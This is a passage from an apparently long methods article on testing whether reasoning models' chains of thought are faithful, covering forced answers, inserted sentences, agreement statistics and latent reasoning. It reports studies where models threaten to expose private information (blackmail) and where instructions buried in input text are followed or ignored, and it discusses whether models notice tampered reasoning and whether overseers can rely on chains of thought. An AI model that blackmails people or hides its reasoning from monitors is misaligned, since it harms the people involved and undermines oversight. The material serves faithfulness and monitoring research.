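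Other methods time the insertion according to what the model has written. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) monitor the text and inject a set phrase whenever the model seems likely to stop or to drift away from logical reasoning. This is meant to improve answers. In a test, however, questions that give the model trouble receive more insertions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the phrase from the difficulty of the question.

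The experimenter can also insert whole sentences into the model's reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that detects trigger strings at the start of the reasoning, at transitions such as "wait" or at the end, and adds a chosen sentence there. When a user asks for an itinerary without commas, for example, the reasoning begins with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." In one test, models had to follow a main instruction and ignore an unrelated one buried in the accompanying text. A 32-billion-parameter model ignored the buried instruction 34.8% of the time in ordinary runs, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt and 50.2% with an inserted sentence. Its performance on the main task hardly changed. Because the inserted sentence added almost no length, its content must have caused the improvement.

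Macar and colleagues found much weaker effects from off-policy text than from on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. In scenarios where models sometimes threaten to expose someone's private information, they inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, barely changed how often the models made threats. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of on-policy ones. Models often ignored the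 off-policy sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them.

The sentence about commas comes at the start and repeats what the user wants, whereas Macar and colleagues' sentences are inserted partway through and oppose a plan the model has already begun to form. An off-policy insertion can thus have a large effect or almost none. If the answer stays the same after an insertion, the experimenter has to read what followed to tell whether the model considered the inserted point and rejected it or never took it up.

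A model might also notice the tampering and behave differently because of it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could detect such changes. They altered half of the chains of thought, warned the models that changes were possible, and asked whether there were any. Accuracy was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's, most results on two of the three question sets were not clearly better than chance. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. This is some reassurance about replayed text, but the study measures only what models report, and a model can fail to flag an odd sentence yet still reason differently because of it. The study also leaves out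 the strongest commercial models, whose interfaces don't allow prefilled reasoning.

### Controls

To show that the forcing changed an answer, an experimenter has to rule out chance and the wording of the inserted text.

Free runs with the same model, question and sampling settings show how often answers vary without any intervention. They are a good baseline for the opened block, where each run produces new reasoning. For budget forcing, they overstate the role of chance, because two free runs can diverge from the first token, while the answers before and after "Wait" share most of their reasoning. A fairer baseline is to replay the original reasoning and sample the answer again without "Wait". If the answer changes in 5% of replays and 12% of extended runs, the extension probably accounts for about 7 percentage points.

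Those 7 points combine the effect of the word with the effect of the additional reasoning. A second insertion of the same length but with neutral content helps to separate them. The neutral text should be ordinary language, because a model may be able to use meaningless filler for computation. When software cuts the reasoning short, Qwen3's stopping phrase mentions limited time, which might push the model towards a hasty answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* therefore compared the phrase with the closing tag alone, measuring how often models take "some" to mean "not all". With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning lowered that share in Qwen3-8B by 21.8 points with the phrase and by 24.4 points with only the closing tag, so the wording mattered little there.

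Each question also needs several samples. At 50% accuracy, a single run on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points, nearly three times the gain that Muennighoff and colleagues measured on the AIME. With 100 samples of a single question, the share that give a particular answer has a standard error of at most 5 points. Prolonged reasoning may need more samples than ordinary runs, since *Does Thinking More Always Help?* found that additional thinking makes a model's outputs more variable.

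## Comparing the forced answers with the free run

To compare the conditions, an experimenter asks the model the same questions under each one, then counts how many answers are right and how many match across conditions. These counts are easy to misread because two answers can match or differ by chance.

### Counting right answers and matches

In an invented example, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, once with force answer and once with force think.

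| | Force think right | Force think wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Force answer right | 45 | 5 |
| Force answer wrong | 25 | 25 (the same wrong option on 15) |

Force answer is right on 45 + 5 = 50 questions and force think on 45 + 25 = 70. The accuracy gain is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{think}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{answer}} = 70\% - 50\% = 20 \text{ points}$$

The agreement rate is the share of questions on which the two conditions give the same answer, right or wrong. For $N$ questions it is

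$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{\text{answer}}(q) = a_{\text{think}}(q)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Here the answers match on 45 + 15 = 60 questions, so agreement is 60%. The 40 mismatches are the 30 questions that only one condition gets right and 10 on which the two conditions choose different wrong options.

The accuracies alone don't determine the agreement rate. If the forced answers are right on 50 of 100 questions and the force think answers on 70, the two could agree on anywhere from 20 to 80 questions. They would agree on 20 if at least one of them were right on every question, because both would then be right on only 20. They would agree on 80 if the force think answers were right on the same 50 questions plus 20 more, and matched the wrong forced answers on the other 30.

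Many individual answers can also change even when the accuracy gain is near zero. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of people standing in a line and asked yes-or-no questions about who was in front of whom. They asked each question in two equivalent wordings. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one wording and 72% on the other, but on about a third of the questions it got exactly one of the two right.

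McNemar's test checks whether an accuracy gain could be due to chance. It uses only the questions that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|5-25|-1)^2}{30} \approx 12.0$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the 20-point gain is unlikely to be luck. The test doesn't show whether 60% is a high or low rate of agreement. That depends on how often the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated, and how often two unrelated sets of answers would match.

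### How often the model agrees with itself

Suppose the experimenter runs force think a second time on the same 100 questions, and the two runs agree on 85. The runs differ only in their random draws, so sampling alone makes 15% of the answers differ. Sampling would then account for about 15 points of the 40% disagreement between force answer and force think. The other 25 points would come from removing the reasoning, or from something else about the forced setup, such as the prefill.

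When Jiang and Zhai sent six models the same prompts twice, self-agreement ranged from 64.8% for Qwen3.5-9B to 96.4% for GPT-4.1. If force answer and force think agreed on 65% of these questions, that would be about as much as one could expect from Qwen3.5-9B but a large drop for GPT-4.1.

Forced answers may also vary more than reasoned ones. GPT-5.4 agreed with itself on 90.3% of the questions about lines without reasoning and on 98.8% with a medium amount. Jiang and Zhai therefore recommend repeating both sides of a comparison. Let $A_{FF}$ be the agreement between two force-answer runs, $A_{TT}$ the agreement between two force-think runs, and $A_{FT}$ the agreement between the conditions. If $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities of answer $i$ under force answer and force think, then, averaged over questions,

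$$\frac{A_{FF} + A_{TT}}{2} - A_{FT} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - s_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the model gives every answer equally often in both conditions, so the left-hand side measures the disagreement that sampling can't explain. If two force-answer runs agree on 75% of the questions, the left-hand side is (75 + 85)/2 − 60 = 20 points. Sampling would then account for 20 of the 40 points of disagreement, rather than 15.

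Forced and reasoned runs need the same temperature for this comparison to work. Suppose a model answers "69" in 70% of its reasoned runs and "71" in the rest. Two reasoned runs agree 58% of the time, but a greedy forced answer of "69" agrees with 70% of the reasoned runs. The agreement among reasoned runs is therefore a ceiling on how well forced answers can match them only when both conditions are equally random.

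Self-agreement also depends on how many runs the experimenter compares at once. Some studies report the share of cases on which every run agrees, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) shows how quickly this share falls as runs are added. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time, three runs 73% and eight runs 43%. Self-agreement should be measured between two runs at a time, because agreement between conditions also compares two answers.

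A forced answer can depend on the wording used to force it, and repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted the same reasoning at the same points with two differently worded demands for an answer. The two wordings drew different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Answers forced before any reasoning may be at least as sensitive to wording, so measuring self-agreement with a single wording probably makes them look more stable than they are.

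### How much agreement chance would produce

Two sets of answers can match often just because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that two answerers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, are both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of questions.

Agreement by chance is also more common when there are fewer options. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that the rate expected from uniform random guessing, 25% with four options, becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1. The 60% in the invented example becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.47.

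That correction ignores accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take both into account. Their measure can use the full answer probabilities, but it also works with single answers. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and $k$ options, two independent answerers who spread their errors evenly over the wrong options would agree at the rate

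$$A_{\text{chance}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1} = 0.5 \times 0.7 + \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{3} = 0.40$$

and the corrected agreement is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.33$$

So two unrelated answerers with the same accuracies would already agree on 40 of the 100 questions.

Real models don't spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times per question with reasoning on and eight times with it off. On four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74–77% of the time with reasoning and 61–65% without. An even spread over the three wrong options would give 33%. These figures compare runs within one mode, not between modes, but they make it plausible that 15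 of the 25 shared failures in the example fall on the same option. If the formula uses 60% instead of one third, chance agreement rises to 44% and $\kappa$ falls to 0.29.

Some wrong options attract nearly every model, so a single estimate of how often wrong answers coincide is crude if applied to all questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare pairs of models and use the other models' answers to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. The same estimate could be used to compare one model's forced answers with its free-run answers.

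A model's answers with and without a chain of thought can also match because the model tends to pick the same letter. Lanham and colleagues had used the rate of agreement between these answers to compare models of different sizes. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) shuffled the options, measured how often a model without a chain of thought still picked the same letter, and divided the agreement rate by that figure. The high scores of the weakest models dropped sharply, because those models had mostly been repeating one letter.

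After the correction, the score closely tracked accuracy, which explained 74% of its variance across models and tasks, compared with 2.5% before. Ranking models by this score therefore largely ranks them by how well they do the task, and Bentham and colleagues caution against using it to measure faithfulness.

Agreement well above chance is weak evidence that a model computes its answer the same way in both conditions. The formulas for chance agreement treat every question as equally hard, but any two competent answerers tend to get the easy questions right and miss the hard ones, so they can agree more often than the formulas predict even if they work differently.

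### Comparing probabilities

Agreement depends only on which answer the model gives, so it stays the same when confidence in that answer falls from 99% to 51%. Goel and colleagues point out that it can also exaggerate a change. If the model gives two options 49% and 51% in one condition, and 51% and 49% in the other, its top answers differ although its state has hardly changed.

Where the experimenter can read the option probabilities, a standard way to compare them is the total variation distance:

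$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - s_i|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. With two options, it is 0.02 for the near-even splits and 0.48 for the fall from 99% to 51%.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, follow just one answer, the one the model gives after its full reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability of that answer when forced early and $s$ its probability after the reasoning. They compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their midpoint $m = (p+s)/2$:

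$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}K(p, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}K(s, m), \qquad K(x,m) = x\log_2\frac{x}{m} + (1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-m}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability of 55% when the model is forced to answer immediately and 95% after it reasons, the divergence is about 0.17. The full score of Yu and colleagues averages the divergence over an answer trajectory, with the reasoning cut after every token.

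The change in confidence is $s - p$, here 40 points. Unlike the divergence, it shows whether reasoning made the answer more or less likely. Both probabilities have to be for the same answer. If a model goes from 90% on A to 90% on B, the probability of its top answer hasn't changed, but the probability of B has risen by at least 80 points.

A chain of thought usually ends by stating its answer, so $s$ is often close to 100%. The change in confidence then depends mostly on the model's initial confidence.

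### Patterns across the three conditions

The free run adds what the model does when nobody interferes. On a single question, the three answers can form the following patterns.

| Pattern | Natural reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | The model can reach this answer without written steps | It guessed, or it favours that option whatever the question |
| Only force answer differs | The model needs written steps and writes them unprompted | The prefill or the answer format spoiled the forced answer |
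| Only force think differs | The free run answered too quickly, and reasoning would have changed the answer | The forcing disturbed the model, for example by prompting doubt |
| All three differ | The answer shifts with the amount of reasoning | The model doesn't know, and each run is a new guess |

The format of a demand for an answer causes wrong answers often enough to matter. Two annotators working with Mo and colleagues examined 134 cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer to repeated demands during a run, and they attributed 19% of them to the format.

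When only the force think answer differs from the free run, the experimenter should first check whether the free run contains reasoning. If it does, skipped reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Another possible cause is budget forcing, which can make answers more variable. Opening a reasoning block and letting the model close it avoids that problem.

One run per condition isn't enough to assign a question to a pattern. If the model answers "69" 70% of the time and "71" otherwise, regardless of condition, all three answers agree only 37% of the time. "Only force answer differs" appears 21% of the time by chance, and so does "only force think differs".

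In the remaining 21% of cases, only the free run differs. This fifth pattern isn't in the table because it has no obvious explanation in terms of reasoning, which makes it useful as a rough control. If it is nearly as common as "only force answer differs", there is little reason to think that the written steps caused the difference.

### When a study counts every match as unfaithful

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) uses the simplest published rule, which counts a chain of thought as faithful if the model's early answer differs from its final one and unfaithful if they match. The study tested self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with four commercial models. The faithfulness score is the share of chains whose answer differs from the early one. With one chain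 per problem, it ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.54 for GPT-5.2.

In the invented example the rule gives 0.40. Of the 40 chains counted as faithful, 25 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 5 did the reverse and 10 replaced one wrong answer with another. The 60 counted as unfaithful include the chains for all 45 questions that the model got right both times. Matching answers on those questions suggest at most that the model didn't need the steps, not that the steps misdescribe its reasoning. Mehta acknowledges that the test concerns necessity and not causal influence.

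The rule also doesn't account for variation between samples. Applied to the two force-think runs that agree on 85 questions, it gives a score of 0.15, although both runs reasoned in full. This can produce odd labels. In one of Mehta's problems, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total number of clips. Five sampled chains answered 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72. If the early answer was the correct 72, the rule labels the four sound derivations unfaithful and the one with the wrong total faithful.

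A model can score high on faithfulness largely because it is bad at answering directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98 of the 100 problems right with a chain of thought and scored 0.44 for faithfulness, meaning its early and final answers differed on 44 problems. The final answer was wrong on at most 2 of those, so the early answer must have been wrong on at least 42. If the model got better at doing these sums without writing them out, its score would fall even if its chains of thought stayed the same.

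Mehta requested the early answers but didn't force them. The prompt was "Answer with ONLY the final numeric answer, no explanation", and the model could write up to 50 tokens, which is enough for a short calculation. Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason despite such requests. If a model reasons both times, it is more likely to reach the same answer twice, and the rule then counts its chain of thought as unfaithful. The token limit could also cut off a calculation and leave an intermediate number as the early answer, in which case the chain of thought would count as faithful. Mehta doesn't state whether the models' built-in reasoning was turned off.

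The most striking result in the study is probably an artefact. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27 with one chain per problem, 0.89 with five and 0.66 with twenty. The model writes each chain without seeing the others, and the request for an early answer never changes, so the average score per chain should be about the same however many chains there are. This counts against Mehta's suggestion that the model overthinks when it has to produce several chains and abandons correct answers. Chance can't explain the jump either, because the standard error for 100 problems with one chain each is only about 0.04. Claude's reported accuracy with five chains, 74.3%, isn't a possible result for 100 problems, so some runs may have been missing or the scoring may have gone wrong.

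## What it shows when the immediate answer matches the reasoned one

When a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, it is tempting to conclude that the reasoning was for show. The argument has four steps:

1. The forced answer is what the model would say without its written steps.
2. It is the same as the answer the model gives after reasoning.
3. So the model did not need the steps to reach that answer.
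4. So the steps are post-hoc: the model wrote them in support of an answer that was already settled.

Lanham and colleagues relied on a version of this argument when they compared models of different sizes by how often the immediate and reasoned answers matched. By this measure, larger models were less faithful. They suggested that a model that can already answer confidently has less use for the steps. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns what the model can do and leaves open whether the steps accurately describe its thinking.

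### Whether the answers really match

Deleting the reasoning removes both its content and the token positions it occupied, so a changed answer could come from either loss. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) separates the two by replacing the reasoning with padding tokens of equal length, which removes the content but keeps the positions. This ambiguity is less of a problem when the answers match, because the model then needed neither the content nor the positions to reach its answer, unless the effects of losing them happened to cancel out. The greater risk with a match is that the model reasoned anyway, for example because the experimenter asked it not to but didn't prevent it.

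The second premise can be true by luck. Suppose a model can reach its reasoned answer directly on a share $u$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. The share of matches in which it really had the answer is then

$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)/k}$$

With $u = 0.4$, this is 73% for four options and 57% for yes-or-no questions. The experimenter can make lucky matches rarer by forcing the answer several times, with the options in a different order each time. If the guesses are independent, the probability of three lucky matches in a row on a four-option question is 1 in 64, and the 73% rises to 98%. A model that always leans towards the most plausible-looking option would still pass, but it does reach the answer without written steps, though by a crude method.

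If the first two premises hold, the third follows almost by definition, though only for that answer to that question.

### From "not needed" to "post-hoc"

The last inference is much weaker. A matching immediate answer suggests that the model doesn't need the written steps to reach that answer, but it may still use them when it writes them out.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review evidence that language models have spare routes of this kind. A model finding the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for square roots and match the question to similar ones from its training. They also cite work on the "Hydra effect", in which one part of a network compensates for another that researchers have disabled. Forcing an immediate answer could therefore make the model rely on a route that contributes little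 when it is free to reason.

Redundancy also affects tests that remove one step at a time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that if a model reasoned through several routes, its steps would look decorative even though it used them all. It estimates that with $k$ routes, removing a step disrupts at most one of them. The effect on the answer could be even smaller, because if each route is enough by itself, the answer stays the same whichever step is removed.

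A defender of the argument can reply that answering directly and reasoning first may not be separate routes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identified internal features active both when a model answered directly and when it used a chain of thought. Disabling them had a similarly large effect in both cases, and features active only during the chain of thought added nothing further. If this holds generally, the model relies on one underlying computation in both cases and has no backup.

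That would make the steps less important as a cause of the answer, but they could still be accurate, as in the Dallas example. In the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes a model whose earlier internal reasoning produces both the chain of thought and the answer. The chain of thought is then a kind of transcript of that reasoning, and deleting it doesn't change the answer. nostalgebraist suggests expecting this on very easy questions.

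Barez and colleagues would not call such a transcript faithful, because they require the conclusion to depend causally on the written steps. The better standard depends on the reader's purpose. An accurate transcript is enough for someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, but an overseer needs causal dependence if they are counting on the model being unable to carry out a plan without first writing it down.

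#### Testing whether the model used the steps

To find out whether a model used steps that it didn't need, an experimenter can alter them and see whether the answer follows. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for individual steps. Let $s$ be a step, $C$ the steps before it, and $s'$ and $C'$ the same text with its numbers slightly changed. If $a^*$ is the model's answer after its full reasoning, two differences measure the step's effect:

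$$N = P(a^* \mid C, s) - P(a^* \mid C, s')$$

$$S = P(a^* \mid C', s) - P(a^* \mid C', s')$$

$N$ measures how much the answer depends on the step when the earlier text is intact. $S$ measures how well the step can lead to the answer when the earlier text is damaged. For example, a model might work out a total and then check it. Altering the check might lower the probability of the answer only from 97% to 96%, because the first calculation is still there. If the first calculation is damaged, the answer could have a probability of 70% with a correct check and 20% with an altered one. Then $N$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 0.50, so the check seems to matter much more by $S$ than by $N$.

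Zhao and colleagues score each step by averaging the absolute values of $N$ and $S$. On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30% of the steps written by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. These steps do appear to be idle, which gives some support to the argument from agreement. A high $S$ is harder to interpret because it shows that the model could use the step when the earlier text was wrong, which is the generator problem again.

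Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish between a model needing its chain of thought and being constrained by it. They took correct chains of thought from Google's Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (grade-school math), 22.3% on MMLU (knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The errors were altered numbers on GSM8K and false statements on the other two, but this doesn't explain the difference, since altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task.

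Jia and Mu conclude that a model goes from not needing the written steps to depending on them as tasks get harder for it. The GSM8K figure doesn't show that Gemma could have done without writing, however, because a model that needs to write out its working can still recover from a mistake in any one line by redoing the sum later in the text. The open-weight models that Ariel and colleagues tested got only about a quarter of GSM8K problems right when forced to answer immediately.

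### A forecasting model that mostly keeps its first answer

Sarfati and colleagues forced immediate answers from EF-32B, a model that the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. A typical question is where a court will hold a hearing. The answers are short free text, so chance matches are less of a concern than with multiple choice. They ran each question ten times without forcing and ten times with it. In the forced runs, they prefilled an empty think block and the opening answer tag, and the model then gave its answer and its confidence as a probability.

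| Question set | Questions | News articles in the prompt | Forced answer matches the most common reasoned answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence, forced and reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 302 | Usually five | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | Usually five | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 330 | Few or none | 56% | 0.78 |

The model stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned. Accuracy also changed little, with reasoning adding 1.9 percentage points on the OpenForesight test set, which resembles the model's training data, and less on the other two.

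On the test set, reasoning raised the probability of the leading candidate answer on 67% of questions, though part of that rise may come from the model copying a conclusion it had just written. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time, so in the remaining 24% the model must have switched to a different wrong answer. The right answer was usually not among the candidates. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already made.

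#### How often the model agrees with itself

The study doesn't report self-agreement for EF-32B, so it's unclear what the 67% should be compared with. It does report a related figure for EF-8B, a smaller model in the same family. The share of ten reasoned runs that gave the most common answer was 66% at a temperature of 0.2 and 30% at a temperature of 2.

EF-32B's forced answer differs from its most common reasoned answer 33% of the time. If its reasoned runs differ from that answer about as often, the mismatches might not reflect any effect of reasoning. If its reasoned runs give the same answer 90% of the time, many of the mismatches must have a cause other than variation between runs, such as the reasoning or the prefill.

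The ceiling on the match rate also depends on whether the forced answer comes from a single run or is the most common answer from ten runs. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, with or without reasoning. A single run matches the most common answer from ten other runs about 66% of the time, while the most common answers from two sets of ten runs match about 82% of the time.

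Low self-agreement would also weaken the claim that the forecast is fixed in advance. If separate reasoned runs end in different answers, the prompt has fixed at most a range of possible answers and their rough odds. The lower match rate on the early 2026 questions could have a similar cause, since the model may guess more when it has no articles to suggest an answer.

#### Which questions benefit from reasoning

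Sarfati and colleagues wanted to know in advance which questions were worth reasoning about. From the forced answer position, they took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1 and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when the model gives a single answer all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. They then split the test questions into thirds.

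| Spread of forced answers | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They read these figures as showing that reasoning helps only in the middle third. But the gain in the top third is also 4 points, and with about 100 questions in each third, the differences between the gains could easily be noise. The three gains average 3.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 1.9 unless the two analyses scored answers differently. The figures do clearly show that the model will probably get questions with a wide spread wrong, with or without reasoning. The prompt contained the right answer for only 5% of these questions, compared with 16% of those with a low spread.

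A simple classifier used the spread and similar signals to decide when the model should answer at once. Across the three sets, this saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens and kept accuracy within about 1 point of full reasoning. If reasoning rarely improves the answer, skipping it is useful regardless of what matching answers show about its role when the model does write it.

Forecasting is also likely to produce many matches, because the model is limited mainly by missing information, which more steps of computation can't supply. More steps did make a large difference on the open-ended mathematics in *Thinking Inertia*.

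### When a model can answer without reasoning

In the discussion under Chua and Evans (2025), *Inference-Time-Compute*, a researcher who had spent about two months trying the tests of Lanham and colleagues pointed out that these tests can never show reasoning to be faithful when the model doesn't need it. The researcher's example was 10 + 10. Any capable model can do this sum without writing anything, so no chain of thought for it could pass, however honest. One would still want a test that could detect a model deceiving its users, even about 10 + 10.

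The obvious remedy is to test each model only on questions that it gets right with reasoning and wrong without it. But these questions differ from model to model. A stronger model is tested on harder questions than a weaker one, so their scores aren't comparable. This remedy also leaves out the easy questions.

Other tests change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it, so they can work even when the model doesn't need the steps to reach its answer. Chua and Evans added cues, such as a professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model acknowledged a cue that had changed its answer. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, 7%. These tests work on many questions where forcing an immediate answer doesn't help, though probably not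 on 10 + 10, since a cue would rarely change that answer.

Sarfati and colleagues ran two tests of this type on EF-8B. In the first, they removed one news article at a time from the prompt. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. In the second, they added a misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

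The model usually acknowledged a planted article but was less likely to acknowledge that a real one was missing. Measuring how often forced and reasoned answers match could not have shown either of these. Probes are another check that works even when the answer doesn't change.

### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models are a hard case for the argument because they leave no text to examine. At each reasoning step, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. After a set number of steps, it writes its answer. Experimenters can remove the latent steps and make the model answer at once, and on some tasks this hardly affects the answers.

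In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested small GPT-2-based models, which they trained separately for each task. The graph task requires following a chain of links between categories, and the arithmetic task uses grade-school word problems. Coconut is a method that gradually replaces written steps with latent ones during training. CODI trains latent reasoning to imitate a version of the model that writes its steps.

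| Model | Graph task, latent steps kept | Graph task, removed | Arithmetic, latent steps kept | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut training, with fixed learned tokens as the latent steps | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with its training stages partly mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

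The first two models needed their latent steps for arithmetic but not for the graph task. The last model did better at arithmetic without them. Its mixed training may have preserved its tendency to write out steps. The early stages of Coconut training use written reasoning, and the model's 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues got from a model trained to write its steps. If so, the model still reasoned when its latent steps were removed.

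Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found much the same split between tasks. They cut the latent models' six reasoning steps to between five and none and looked for the step after which the answer no longer changed. On two sets of logic problems, the latent models rarely needed any of the steps, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. On arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its reasoning.

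Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found out why latent reasoning had seemed to help with logic. On one of the logic sets, a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately scored 76.0%, while Coconut scored 98.0%. But Coconut's training had also included worked solutions, which the other model's had not. When they trained single models that could answer either immediately or after latent steps, Coconut did no better with the latent steps than without, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage had come from the training, which became clear when the same model was forced to answer immediately instead of being compared with a separately trained one.

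Aswal and colleagues caution that a model may use its latent steps even if removing them leaves its answers unchanged, since other circuits may compensate. To check, they ran each model on a different question, restored the activations from the original question at chosen positions, and measured how far this recovered the original output. On the graph task, restoring the latent steps recovered none of it. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps together had a strong effect, and in three of the four models the effect was larger than that of restoring the prompt.

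They then amplified the latent steps along the directions that most affected the answer. Even on the graph task, strong amplification changed two models' answers significantly more often than amplification in random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of latent steps is a matter of degree. However, they amplified by factors of up to 100, so the result shows that the steps could steer the answer, not that they normally do. On the graph task, the removal and restoration tests both suggest that the steps contribute almost nothing. The conclusion drawn from agreement is therefore probably correct there, but the restoration test was needed to rule out a spare route.

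A removal test can also miss the effects of latent steps on one another. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a step with little direct effect on the answer may still influence later steps that have a larger one.

Models that reason about images in latent vectors often keep their answers too when those vectors are replaced. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent steps of four such models with uninformative tokens, and for each model at least one kind of replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that swapping the latent steps had little effect, but replacing a small Qwen3 model's written reasoning with adversarial reasoning lowered its accuracy from 70.67% to 35.33%.

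Different training can make a model depend on its latent steps. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes a method that combines information from the context with the latent vectors. When models trained this way could not use their latent steps at test time, accuracy fell by 9.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 6.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

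## What it shows when the answers differ

If a model's answer changes once an experimenter removes the reasoning, the obvious conclusion is that the written steps did the work. The argument has three steps:

1. Forced to answer at once, the model gives a different answer from the one it gives after reasoning.
2. So it needs the written steps to reach its reasoned answer.
3. So the text contains the reasoning that led to that answer.

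Different answers support a firmer conclusion than matching ones. A model that gives the same answer both ways may still have used its reasoning steps, but a model whose direct answer is reliably different can't have reached its reasoned answer by the direct route alone. However, answers can also differ by chance or because the forced format disrupted the reply. A model that needs text before its answer may need only the extra tokens, regardless of their content. The reasoned answer also isn't necessarily better than the direct one.

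### Chance and disruption

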